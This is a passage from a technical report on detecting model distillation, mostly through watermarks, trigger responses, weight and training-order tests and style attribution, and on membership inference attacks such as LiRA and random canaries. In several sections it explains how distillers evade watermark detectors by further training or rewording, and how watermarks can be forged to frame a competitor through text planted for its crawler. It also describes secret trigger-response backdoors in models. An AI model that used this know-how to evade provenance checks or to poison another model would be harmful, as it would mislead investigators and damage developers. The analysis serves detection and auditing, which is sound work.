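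A tiny p-value can also come from testing the wrong null hypothesis. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, and that student models trained on o1's answers do too. They measured this preference in four such students and in nine models that they did not expect to have learned from o1. When the null hypothesis was no preference at all, the results were significant for all four students, but also for three of the other nine models, one with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A model can have a slight preference for reasons other than training on o1's answers, and enough data will make that preference significant. The size of the effect was more informative, since it was at least 0.057 in the students and at most 0.037 in the other models.

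### Counting watermarked tokens

A provider can mark its model's answers so that it can later test whether a suspect model was trained on them. A language model normally picks each token at random from a list of likely candidates. A text watermark makes that choice depend on a secret key and the few tokens before it, which leaves a pattern that readers can't see but the key holder can check for.

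In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the key and the preceding tokens select part of the vocabulary as "preferred", and the model picks preferred tokens more often than it otherwise would. The preferred part changes with the preceding tokens. Suppose it is always half the vocabulary, and an investigator scores 10,000 independent tokens. Unmarked text should contain about 5,000 preferred tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. If the investigator counts 5,200, then

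z = (5,200 − 5,000) / 50 = 4

and the p-value is about 0.00003, or one in 30,000.

Repeated text breaks the assumption that the tokens are independent. The same token after the same preceding tokens is either always preferred or never preferred, so counting it again adds no evidence. Suppose the 10,000 tokens consist of 400 distinct combinations of a token and its preceding tokens, each occurring 25 times, as might happen if a chatbot uses the same stock phrases in every answer. The 5,200 preferred tokens are then 208 preferred combinations out of 400. The standard deviation of the count for 400 combinations is 10, so z is 0.8 and the p-value is about 0.21.

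*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each combination only once and ignores combinations that appeared in the prompt. Investigators often prompt the suspect with the teacher's watermarked text, and a model that was never trained on the teacher's outputs would otherwise appear to have been if it copied phrases from the prompt.

### How a watermark survives in a student

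A student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked answers picks up a faint version of the watermark, an effect that Sander and colleagues call radioactivity. It is faint because the tokens the watermark favors after one phrase are unrelated to those it favors after another, so the student shows the preference only after phrases it saw in training. An investigator who can see the suspect's token probabilities can feed it the teacher's watermarked text, which supplies those phrases, and check its prediction at each position. With access only to the suspect's text, the investigator has to prompt it and wait for those phrases to appear in its output.

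Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned another Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs. With access to the fine-tuned model's predictions, they could detect that it had trained on watermarked text with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

The evidence was far stronger when the testers had a good idea of which answers the student had trained on. The p-value was typically around 10⁻⁶ when 0.1% of the stored answers they considered were in the student's training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% were. A provider that has already linked the accounts in a campaign knows which answers they received, so it can run a much better test.

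### Detecting a watermark from text alone

Many suspects are available only through an API that returns text. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, describe a detector for this situation, called WM-Basin, which they developed at Meta. It compares gradients instead of counting tokens:

1. The provider has the teacher answer 512 questions under its real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in public.
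2. A small unrelated model serves as a probe. For each set of answers, the software computes the average gradient, which is the change to the probe's weights that would make those answers more likely.
3. The software does the same for the suspect's answers to different questions on the same subject.
4. It removes from every gradient the directions in which ordinary, undistilled models vary, so that shared features such as the layout of a maths answer don't dominate.
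5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by the cosine between their gradients and the suspect's.

The p-value is (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000. Since the real key and the decoys come from the same random generator, the real key is equally likely to take any rank if the suspect model was not trained on the provider's outputs. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a provider that wants to test hundreds of models needs many more decoys.

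Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models with 24 architectures, all trained on mathematical reasoning from one teacher model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the text-only detector of Sander and colleagues. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, WM-Basin detected 45% and the text-only detector 1.3%.

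The table gives further results at a false-positive rate of 1%, for a student with 3 billion weights and a watermark that depends on one preceding token.

| Conditions | WM-Basin | Sander and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 43% |
| Teacher's answers less random (temperature 0.5) | 100% | 7% |
| Student's weights rounded to 8 bits | 100% | 50% |
| Test questions from a different advanced maths set | 74% | 49% |
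| Test questions from school maths | 14% | 13% |
| Test questions about programming | 5% | 19% |
| Student trained further on multilingual maths | 16% | 34% |
| Student trained further on general reasoning | 1% | 15% |

WM-Basin is much better under favourable conditions, but a distiller can defeat it by training the student further on ordinary text. After further training on general reasoning, WM-Basin did no better than chance, and the older method did better. The watermark was still in the students' weights, since a detector with access to their predictions found it in 82% of them when given the distiller's training data. Further reinforcement learning, by contrast, did not hide the watermark from WM-Basin.

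The investigator also has to guess which subject the distiller was interested in. A student that learned maths from the teacher shows almost no sign of distillation when the questions are about programming, so a negative result covers only the subject tested. Detection also depends on how much of the student's training data was watermarked. Chang and colleagues found that, with a watermark that depended on three preceding tokens, WM-Basin performed at chance when no more than 10% of the student's training answers were watermarked, and detected over 90% of students when 75% were.

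### The watermark on Claude

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID. The stated purpose is to comply with the EU AI Act, not to detect distillation. The watermark is unlikely to help prove that anyone trained on the exchanges counted in Anthropic's February and September reports, because those exchanges took place before the announcement.

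The watermark works only where several words would fit equally well. According to Anthropic, facts and program code therefore carry less of it, and distillers often want code. Mathematical reasoning seems to leave enough choice, since WM-Basin flagged all 50 students whose teacher used SynthID in the one-token version of the test, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic is also adding the watermark to older models, but warns that it may be unreliable for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when a customer changes the settings that control randomness, which a distiller could do on purpose.

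A distiller could also have another model reword the answers before training on them. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely but that replacing every word will. Rewording costs money and may remove some of the qualities that made the answers worth copying.

A positive watermark test on a student model would be evidence that it learned from Claude's text. The investigator would still need account records to find out who collected the text, because the watermark doesn't identify the customer.

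### Planted triggers

Developers can also train a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, in effect a harmless backdoor. If the response is a random eight-digit number, a model that wasn't trained on the first model's outputs would produce it by chance about once in 100 million attempts. This test needs only text, and its false-positive rate is easy to calculate.

Planting a secret prompt and response in a model works better against stolen weights than against extraction. A copy of the weights contains the secret response, but a student model learns only from the answers it receives, and a distiller who doesn't know the secret prompt won't send it. Subliminal learning could pass a planted preference to the student, but only if the two models are related. To mark a student with planted responses, the provider would have to give unusual answers to prompts that distillers are likely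 to send, and ordinary customers would receive those answers too.

### Tests that need no planted mark

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods for detecting distillation often rely on watermarks that the owner added in advance. If the owner didn't add one, the investigator has to find a feature of the teacher's ordinary output that the student could have acquired only by training on that output.

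Dataset inference, a method by Maini and colleagues, compares a suspect model's performance on examples the developer trained on with its performance on held-back examples from the same source. An independently trained model should do equally well on both. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the held-back set has to remain private, because a copier who obtained it could train on it and erase the difference. Dataset inference adds up weak evidence from many examples, so it can succeed where a test of a single record would be inconclusive.

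A provider could adapt this to extraction by generating two answers to each prompt from a suspicious account, sending one at random and storing the other. A model that never trained on the sent answers should assign them a higher probability than the stored ones about half the time. If the suspect model assigned the sent answer a higher probability for 5,200 of 10,000 independent prompts, z would again be 4. The provider would need access to the suspect model's probabilities, and generating the answers would cost twice as much.

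#### Comparing two versions of the suspect

Rawat and colleagues use an earlier version of the suspect as a reference. They collect answers from several possible teachers and calculate how much better the suspect predicts each teacher's answers than the earlier version did. Suppose the average loss fell from 1.2 to 0.9 on teacher A's answers and from 1.0 to 0.9 on teacher B's. The suspect predicts both equally well, but it improved by 0.3 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, so A is the more likely teacher.

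The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students in a controlled experiment with four candidates. In practice, the real teacher may not be among the candidates, so Rawat and colleagues accuse the leading candidate only if it beats the runner-up by more than a threshold on two sets of questions. With a threshold set on other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 and produced no false positives when they removed the real teacher from the list. With a threshold set without any students of the real teacher, it falsely identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. On seven publicly released models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it detected six and produced no false positives.

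A teacher model is much harder to identify when its reasoning is hidden. The researchers never identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher when they used only its final answers. Outsiders testing for distillation from Claude or GPT have the same problem, because those services withhold the full reasoning. The providers have that reasoning, so they could run a better test than an independent examiner. Identification also fell from 100% to 50% when the distiller had given a Llama teacher highly customised instructions.

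Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three models with unknown teachers.

| Suspect | Reference | Candidates at or near the top |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1, QwQ-32B-Preview |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview |

The result for QwQ-32B is the most credible because the reference model is a close relative and DeepSeek released R1 between the two versions. The GPT-OSS result shows the risk of reading too much into such rankings. Its reference model, GPT-2 XL, is years older and very different, and DeepSeek-R1 may itself have learned from o1. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call all three results preliminary.

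#### Training examples of guilt and innocence

Another approach is to train "shadow" models, some on the teacher's outputs and some without them, and see which group the suspect resembles. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning. The test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, using a 7-billion-weight Qwen teacher and 3-billion-weight Llama suspects.

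The innocent shadow models were trained only on reference answers, with no reasoning, so the test may have partly detected training on reasoning in general. A real competitor might have trained on reasoning from a different model or from its own, and a useful test has to recognise those cases as innocent.

### Copied weights and training order

If the suspect's weights are available, the investigator can check whether the developer started from the victim's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of the units inside a layer. Units can swap places without changing the model's output, so their order is arbitrary and differs between training runs. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then calculates the rank correlation between the two orders. The correlation should be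 close to zero for independently trained models and high if one was fine-tuned from the other, because fine-tuning leaves the order mostly intact.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama 2 architecture. The test found all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and a copy that developers had trained on 750 billion more tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

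A copier can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a version that aligns the units before comparing them and also works on models with different architectures. It reliably distinguished related from unrelated pairs of models, but its output only behaves like a p-value and has no mathematical guarantee.

Neither version detects distillation, because a student trained from scratch on another model's answers still begins from its own random weights.

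One test uses the order of the victim's training data and needs only probabilities from the suspect. A language model tends to assign slightly higher probability to recent training examples than to earlier ones, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate the rank correlation between each example's position in the victim's training run and its likelihood under the suspect. If the training data was shuffled at random, an independent model should show no correlation. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of only 0.02 gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

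That experiment covered copied weights, so it doesn't show that a distilled student inherits enough of the effect to detect. In a related test, Kuditipudi and colleagues reran the last part of the victim model's training on reshuffled data and could then recognise the model's text from a few hundred tokens. If a court gave an examiner access to the competitor's training data, this test could help check whether the answers in it came from the victim's model, even without a watermark.

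### Writing style and named commercial models

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the writing styles of 34 current commercial models from 11 companies. They had the models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the company behind each text. The three best detectors (Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The detectors attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

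This fits the accusations against Moonshot and Zhipu, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. But a detector that doesn't recognise a new model may attribute its text to a company it knows. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases in which open models' texts were attributed to Claude, because the detectors mentioned few features specific to Claude's style. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions. The detectors mentioned Claude's dry wit, for example, far more often for their texts than for those of earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

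The comparison with earlier versions makes the evidence more convincing, but it doesn't provide a p-value. Desai and colleagues could not measure how often the detectors make false accusations, because that would require recent models known not to have been trained on Claude's text. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a copy resembles its original.

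### Innocent explanations

Besides scraping the teacher's answers from the web, a developer can unknowingly buy them from paid annotators, some of whom have used ChatGPT to do their tasks, as Sander and colleagues note. A watermark test would correctly show that the suspect trained on the teacher's answers, but not that its developer deliberately collected them. A less sensitive test such as WM-Basin can be more useful here, because answers collected by accident will rarely make up more than 10% of a fine-tuning set, so a positive result is harder to explain that way.

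Public datasets are harder to rule out, because a developer can download thousands of another model's answers without opening an account. The provider can limit the test to answers that it sent to the suspicious accounts and that appear nowhere online. As a control, it can run the same test on answers it sent to unrelated customers. If the suspect model shows traces of the first group but not the control group, the data probably came through the suspicious accounts.

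Two models may also resemble each other because they share an ancestor or a teacher. If two companies fine-tune the same open model, a weight test will correctly show that the results are related, even though neither company copied the other. The investigator should compare both models with every plausible ancestor. Release dates can rule out some candidates for a shared teacher.

A model's claim to be Claude is weak evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot calls itself Claude, and a model trained on them may repeat the claim. The answer may also have come from Claude itself, if the company forwards requests as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did. Forwarding would invalidate any test run through an API, because the investigator would be testing the teacher instead of the suspect. A forwarded answer should carry the teacher's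 watermark at full strength, so a few long answers might be enough to detect it, whereas WM-Basin uses about a million tokens to detect the trace in a student. If the suspect's weights are public, testing a downloaded copy is safer.

### Forged evidence

Watermarks can be forged. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that a student model can learn to generate text with its teacher's watermark, and warns that someone could use this to produce damaging text and blame the teacher's owner. A forger could also use the technique to frame a competitor by publishing a large amount of watermarked text where the competitor's crawler will collect it. The competitor's next model could then test positive for the watermark.

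An accuser could also fabricate evidence. Someone who tried 30,000 watermark keys on an innocent model's text would expect about one to give a z-score of 4 or more by chance, and could present it as the real key. Similarly, in the training-order test, an accuser could sort the training examples by their likelihood under the suspect model and claim that this was the original order. To prevent both, a developer can deposit a cryptographic hash of its key and training order with a third party before the suspect model comes out, so that an examiner can later check that neither has changed.

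With WM-Basin, an examiner should also generate all 1,000 sets of answers independently. If the accuser used a newer version of the teacher for the real key than for the decoys, the real key might rank first for reasons unrelated to the watermark. Weight tests show that two models are related but not which came first, so a thief could publish the stolen model and accuse its owner of copying. Dated checkpoints from early in training would help the real owner, since someone who stole only the finished weights would not have them.

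## Testing whether one record was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. A patient might want such a test if she suspects that a hospital trained a prediction model on her discharge record, since she can't look the record up in the model's weights. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried this on classifiers trained by commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's, using data that included hospital discharges. Membership can be sensitive even if nothing else leaks, because a person whose record is in a training set of cancer patients presumably has cancer.

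The tester must decide whether the developer trained the model on a dataset that included the record or on one that left it out. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the task as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester a random training example or a fresh example from the same source. The tester can query the model and draw more data from the source before guessing which kind of example it was. Because both kinds come from the same source, the tester can't tell them apart from the example alone and has to rely on the model.

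The simplest test flags a record if the model's loss on it is low, since training lowers the loss on training examples. This test can wrongly flag records that are easy for any model to predict. For example, a language model will assign a high probability to "the capital of France is Paris" even if that exact sentence was not in its corpus.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects for this by measuring how other models behave on the same record:

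1. The tester trains a number of reference models (also called shadow models) in the same way as the target. Each one trains on a random half of a large pool of similar data, so about half of them see the record.
2. The tester runs the record through every reference model and writes down a score. For classifiers this is usually log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, because these values roughly follow a bell curve.
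3. The tester fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record (IN) and another to the scores from models that did not (OUT). This takes only four numbers, a mean and a variance for each curve.
4. The tester runs the record through the target model and divides the height of the IN curve at the target's score by the height of the OUT curve there. The result is the likelihood ratio.
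5. If the ratio is above a threshold, the tester flags the record as a member.

Suppose the target's score for a record is 4.5, which means a probability of about 99% for the correct label. If the OUT scores for that record centre on 2 and the IN scores on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is about 20. This means the score is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it did not. For an easier record, the OUT scores might centre on 4.4 and the IN scores on 4.6. The same score then gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

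Neyman and Pearson proved that, at a given false-positive rate, thresholding the likelihood ratio catches at least as many members as any other test. This result holds for the exact ratio computed on the whole model. LiRA reduces the model to a single score and assumes that score follows a normal distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Each reference model trains on a random half of the pool, so one set of models can test every record in it. Testing a record from outside the pool would require new IN models. *GLiRA* (2024) describes an "offline" version that takes less computation. It trains only OUT models and checks whether the target's score is unusual for a model that never saw the record. This version uses less information but needs no new training to test another record.

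### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to report how often an attack guessed right on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show why this is a poor measure. The first determines with certainty whether 0.1% of people were in the training data and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is practically useless.

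Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real test when they trained a classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, held back another 25,000, and applied the simple loss test. Its overall accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, as the test predicted. So the test could rule records out of the training set, but it could hardly ever show that a record was in it.

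AUC, the ranking measure in Khilar's timing tests, has a similar weakness. It averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, including those above 50%, which are too high to support an accusation.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss test detected no members of the training set. LiRA detected about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

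### How much one flag should change an investigator's mind

An attack with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1% flags a member 50 times as often as a non-member, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 50. How far to trust the flag also depends on the base rate, which for a single record is the prior, or the probability of membership before the test:

odds after the flag = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

A prior probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 50 gives odds of 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34%, so it is still more likely that the record was not in the training data.

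| Probability before the test | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 98% |

The prior has to come from outside the test. For example, if the developer says it trained on one in ten pages of a website, 10% is a sensible prior for a page from that site. Published evaluations usually contain equal numbers of members and non-members, which implies a 50% prior and makes almost any flag look convincing. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) criticises this practice and measures LiRA's precision with members making up at most 10% of the records. It also sets the thresholds from the reference models, because a real tester doesn't have a list of the target's members to tune them on. LiRA was significantly weaker against models trained with standard methods for preventing overconfidence on the training data.

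A negative result is very weak evidence that a record was not in the training data. The attack in the example leaves 95% of members and 99.9% of non-members unflagged, so a negative result lowers the probability that a record was a member only from 1% to 0.95%. A developer can't cite such a result as proof that someone's record was left out.

### Strong attacks on language models

Training LiRA's reference models takes a lot of compute, so for years researchers tested language models mainly with weaker attacks that did not need them. These attacks often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or whether language models reveal little about individual records.

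To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained each model on a random half of a pool of passages from C4, the web text corpus mentioned earlier. The largest pool contained 100 million passages, whereas earlier studies of strong attacks had used fewer than 100,000.

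Hayes and colleagues first measured how many reference models LiRA needs. Going from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, from 8 to 64 by another 7.6%, and from 128 to 256 by only 0.2%, so they used 128 from then on. The table shows results for target models trained once on each passage, with about 20 training tokens per weight.

| Weights in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
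| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA scored above random guessing (0.5) at every size but never reached 0.7, even though the testers knew the training method and had data from the same source as the training data. So the earlier attacks were too weak, and language models trained in the usual way also reveal little about most of their records.

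In this experiment, model size had no simple effect on how well the attack worked. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size because they increased the training data in proportion to the model, and they suggest that small differences between training runs may explain some of the variation. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million passages, the larger models were consistently easier to attack.

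Repeating the training data has a clearer effect. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 when the model was trained once on the whole training set, and 0.744 when it was trained twice on half of it. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, so these tests should work better on a fine-tuning set than on a pretraining corpus, although this experiment covered only pretraining.

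These results are hard to extend to commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger. Nobody is likely to run LiRA on a commercial model. If each reference model cost as much as the retraining runs estimated earlier, 128 of them would cost about $4.5 million for a model with 13 billion weights and $7.7 billion for one with 520 billion.

Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. The RMIA attack can work with only one or two reference models, and Tao and Shokri (2026) treat it as the state of the art and build on it in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*. But Hayes and colleagues found LiRA more effective than RMIA on their language models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* uses the spread of the target model's losses instead of reference models. On image classifiers,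 this method predicted LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with a typical error of 0.03. It could help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release, but it can't show whether a particular record was in the training data.

### Verdicts that change with the random seed

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether LiRA's classification of a record depends on random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million weights on the same roughly 500,000 passages, changing only the random seed, and attacked every copy with the same reference models.

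The overall results hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.752 ± 0.007. (This was higher than in the table because the training set was much smaller than usual for a model of this size.) The verdicts on individual passages varied far more. At an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that between 52 and 75 of the 127 copies produced a "member" verdict for the passage. With a looser definition of instability, the figure was 39.8%.

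A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags were on passages whose verdicts behaved like coin flips, and 42% were on passages whose verdicts were at least highly unstable. The recency effect that makes the training-order test for copied weights possible may be part of the reason. In a related experiment, passages from late in training were easier to identify, so the same passage could be identifiable in one copy but not in another. Longer passages also tended to be easier to identify.

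An unstable flag can still be useful. Suppose half of the models trained on a certain passage would flag it, but only one in 1,000 of those trained without it would. A flag would then be excellent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 500. But nobody knows the second rate for that passage. Hayes and colleagues show an example in which the IN and OUT curves overlap heavily, so models trained without the passage could well cross the threshold too.

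The advertised false positive rate (FPR) doesn't give the risk of wrongly flagging a particular record, because it is an average over many records. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every record outside the training data has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, or that one in 1,000 of them is flagged every time. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) warns that a pooled rate is not calibrated for individual records, and that measuring the rate for one record requires many target models.

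### Why an outsider cannot measure the false-positive rate

Authors, newspapers and picture agencies have sued AI developers for training on their work. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference can't prove that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. To convince a judge, the text's owner has to show that the model would be unlikely to behave as it does if the developer had left the text out. The relevant FPR is therefore how often the test would flag models trained without the text. Measuring it requires a sample of such models, which the owner can't train because they don't know the rest of the training data or the training method. They also couldn't afford to repeat the training.

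Investigators usually estimate the false-positive rate instead by running the test on other texts that the model can't have seen, such as texts written after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues give a small example of how wrong this estimate can be. In it, models trained without a certain text have a loss on it of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, while their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly conclude that half of these models were trained on the text, even though its false-positive rate on the other texts is zero.

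The argument depends on access to the data and training code, and on the cost of training models. The developer has the data and code, and could in principle train models without the text. If it still has the corpus, though, it can simply search for the text, and so can a court-appointed examiner. An outsider could also train such models if the original model is small and its data and training code are public. The commercial models in the lawsuits are not small, and their data and training code are not public.

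The test is inadequate even for a civil court, which may accept less certainty than a scientific journal. The owner still needs a likelihood ratio to claim that membership is more likely than not, and that ratio has the unknown false positive rate in its denominator.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks which correctly identify a member often also flag similar records that were not in the training data. They imagine an auditor who tells a jury that a company used a sensitive record. The company replies by running the auditor's test on similar records that it never used, and the test flags many of them as members. The test may still show that the company trained on data of that kind.

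### Benchmarks that measured publication dates

For a time, published results suggested that membership inference worked well on large language models, with AUCs of around 0.8. Most researchers had no random split of members and non-members for these models, so they treated texts from before the training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reviewed the attacks in *SoK* and found that most evaluations relied on data collected after the fact in this way.

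Choosing members and non-members by date is a problem because old and new texts differ. In one common benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. A non-member may begin "On 6 February 2023 a referendum was held", and anyone who reads the date knows it can't have been in the training data.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested how far this alone could explain the results. Simple methods that classified the texts without querying the model reliably told members from non-members, and did so better than the published attacks. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore no evidence that an attack detects membership. Hayes and colleagues note that when other researchers tested the attacks on randomly split data, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

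Zhang and colleagues consider two ways to fix the comparison. The first is to select non-members that resemble the members more closely, which reduces the bias but produces a test that has little power and applies to few texts. The second is to compare a published text with versions its author kept private, such as earlier drafts.

A newspaper may find that a model assigns a higher probability to a published article than to its unpublished drafts. This doesn't show that the developer trained on the newspaper's site, because the model could have learned the published wording from other sites that quoted the article but not the drafts. Dataset inference for copied models is open to the same objection if the recipient posted online the answers it received.

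### Random canaries

Data owners can get around the missing FPR if they plan ahead by adding a canary, which is a random string, to a text before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that puts a random nine-digit number in each article. To test a model later, the site computes the model's loss on the article's real number and on the numbers it could have used instead, then ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

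If the model never trained on the number, the real one is equally likely to have any rank. So if the site makes an accusation only when the real number is among the lowest k of N possible numbers,

FPR ≤ k / N

With nine digits, N is a billion, and the real number would rank among the lowest 1,000 by chance at most once in a million times. The argument works for any model, since only k numbers can be in the first k places of a ranking. The randomness comes from the site's choice of number, so the test requires no retraining. Querying a model a billion times is impractical, but the site can compare the real number with a random sample of alternatives. With 9,999 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

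The guarantee holds only if the newspaper draws the number uniformly at random and the number had no other route into the model. An editor who picks numbers that look nice breaks the first condition. Readers are less likely to quote a meaningless number than a striking sentence, but another site that copies the whole article will copy the number too. The test then still shows that the model trained on the article's text, but not that the developer took the text from the newspaper. The newspaper should also deposit a hash of its numbers in advance, as a provider would for a watermark key.

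A larger practical weakness is that a canary may leave no trace in the model. The developer's cleaning software may delete strings of random digits, or the canary may appear only once among trillions of tokens and the model may retain almost nothing of it. Repeating the same canary across many pages makes it easier to learn but also easier for the developer to filter out.

Using different canaries and combining the evidence is often better. Suppose a publisher puts a separate random number in each of 1,000 articles and compares each with one random alternative. A model that wasn't trained on the articles should assign the real number a higher probability in about 500 of them. If the model does so in 580, z is about 5 and the p-value is about one in 5 million. This would be strong evidence that the developer trained on some of the articles, but it would not show which ones.

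Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks that owners add to their data before publishing it. The reasoning is the same as for canaries if the owner ranks a randomly chosen key against decoys, as in WM-Basin.

These methods don't help people whose data is already in a corpus without a canary, which includes most of the people likely to complain. In a few cases, however, a leaked record contains a randomly generated password or account-recovery code. This can serve as an unplanned canary because the system that issued it was equally likely to issue any other value. Telephone numbers and dates of birth are less suitable because some values are much more common than others.

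### Verbatim reproduction

The other sound method Zhang and colleagues describe is to make the model reproduce a long stretch of the text. This requires no planning, and the tester doesn't have to retrain the model to estimate the false positive rate, because a model that had never seen the text would have a negligible chance of reproducing it word for word.

The chance that a model will reproduce a passage it hasn't seen depends on the text. Suppose the passage is from a news article and the model guesses each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. Its chance of getting 50 words in a row right is about one in 10¹⁵. But if the passage is a standard legal notice and the model predicts each word with 99% accuracy, the chance is about 60%. The tester should therefore choose a distinctive passage and search the web for copies of it. As with canaries, if there are copies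 elsewhere, the model may have learned the passage from one of them.

The method also misses most members, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data. Failing to extract a record therefore doesn't show that it was absent. Testers can't use LiRA to find promising records to extract either. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA identified most easily in one of their models, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it would produce the next 50. They found no correlation between a passage's vulnerability to LiRA and its vulnerability to extraction.

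When the model reproduces the passage, the tester should save the full prompt to show that the passage wasn't in it. The tester should also switch off web search and any connected database, because a chatbot that has just fetched the article can quote it perfectly without having trained on it.

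## Measuring how much training data a model leaks

A developer that finds a customer's address in a chatbot's answer has to work out how many other people's details the model could reproduce. The count depends on what the tester already knows and how many attempts they make, so different measures can give very different results for the same model.

### Exposure of a planted secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a measure of how well a model has learned a canary. It uses the canary's rank among all its possible values, as in the news site's test, with the most probable value first:

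exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank)

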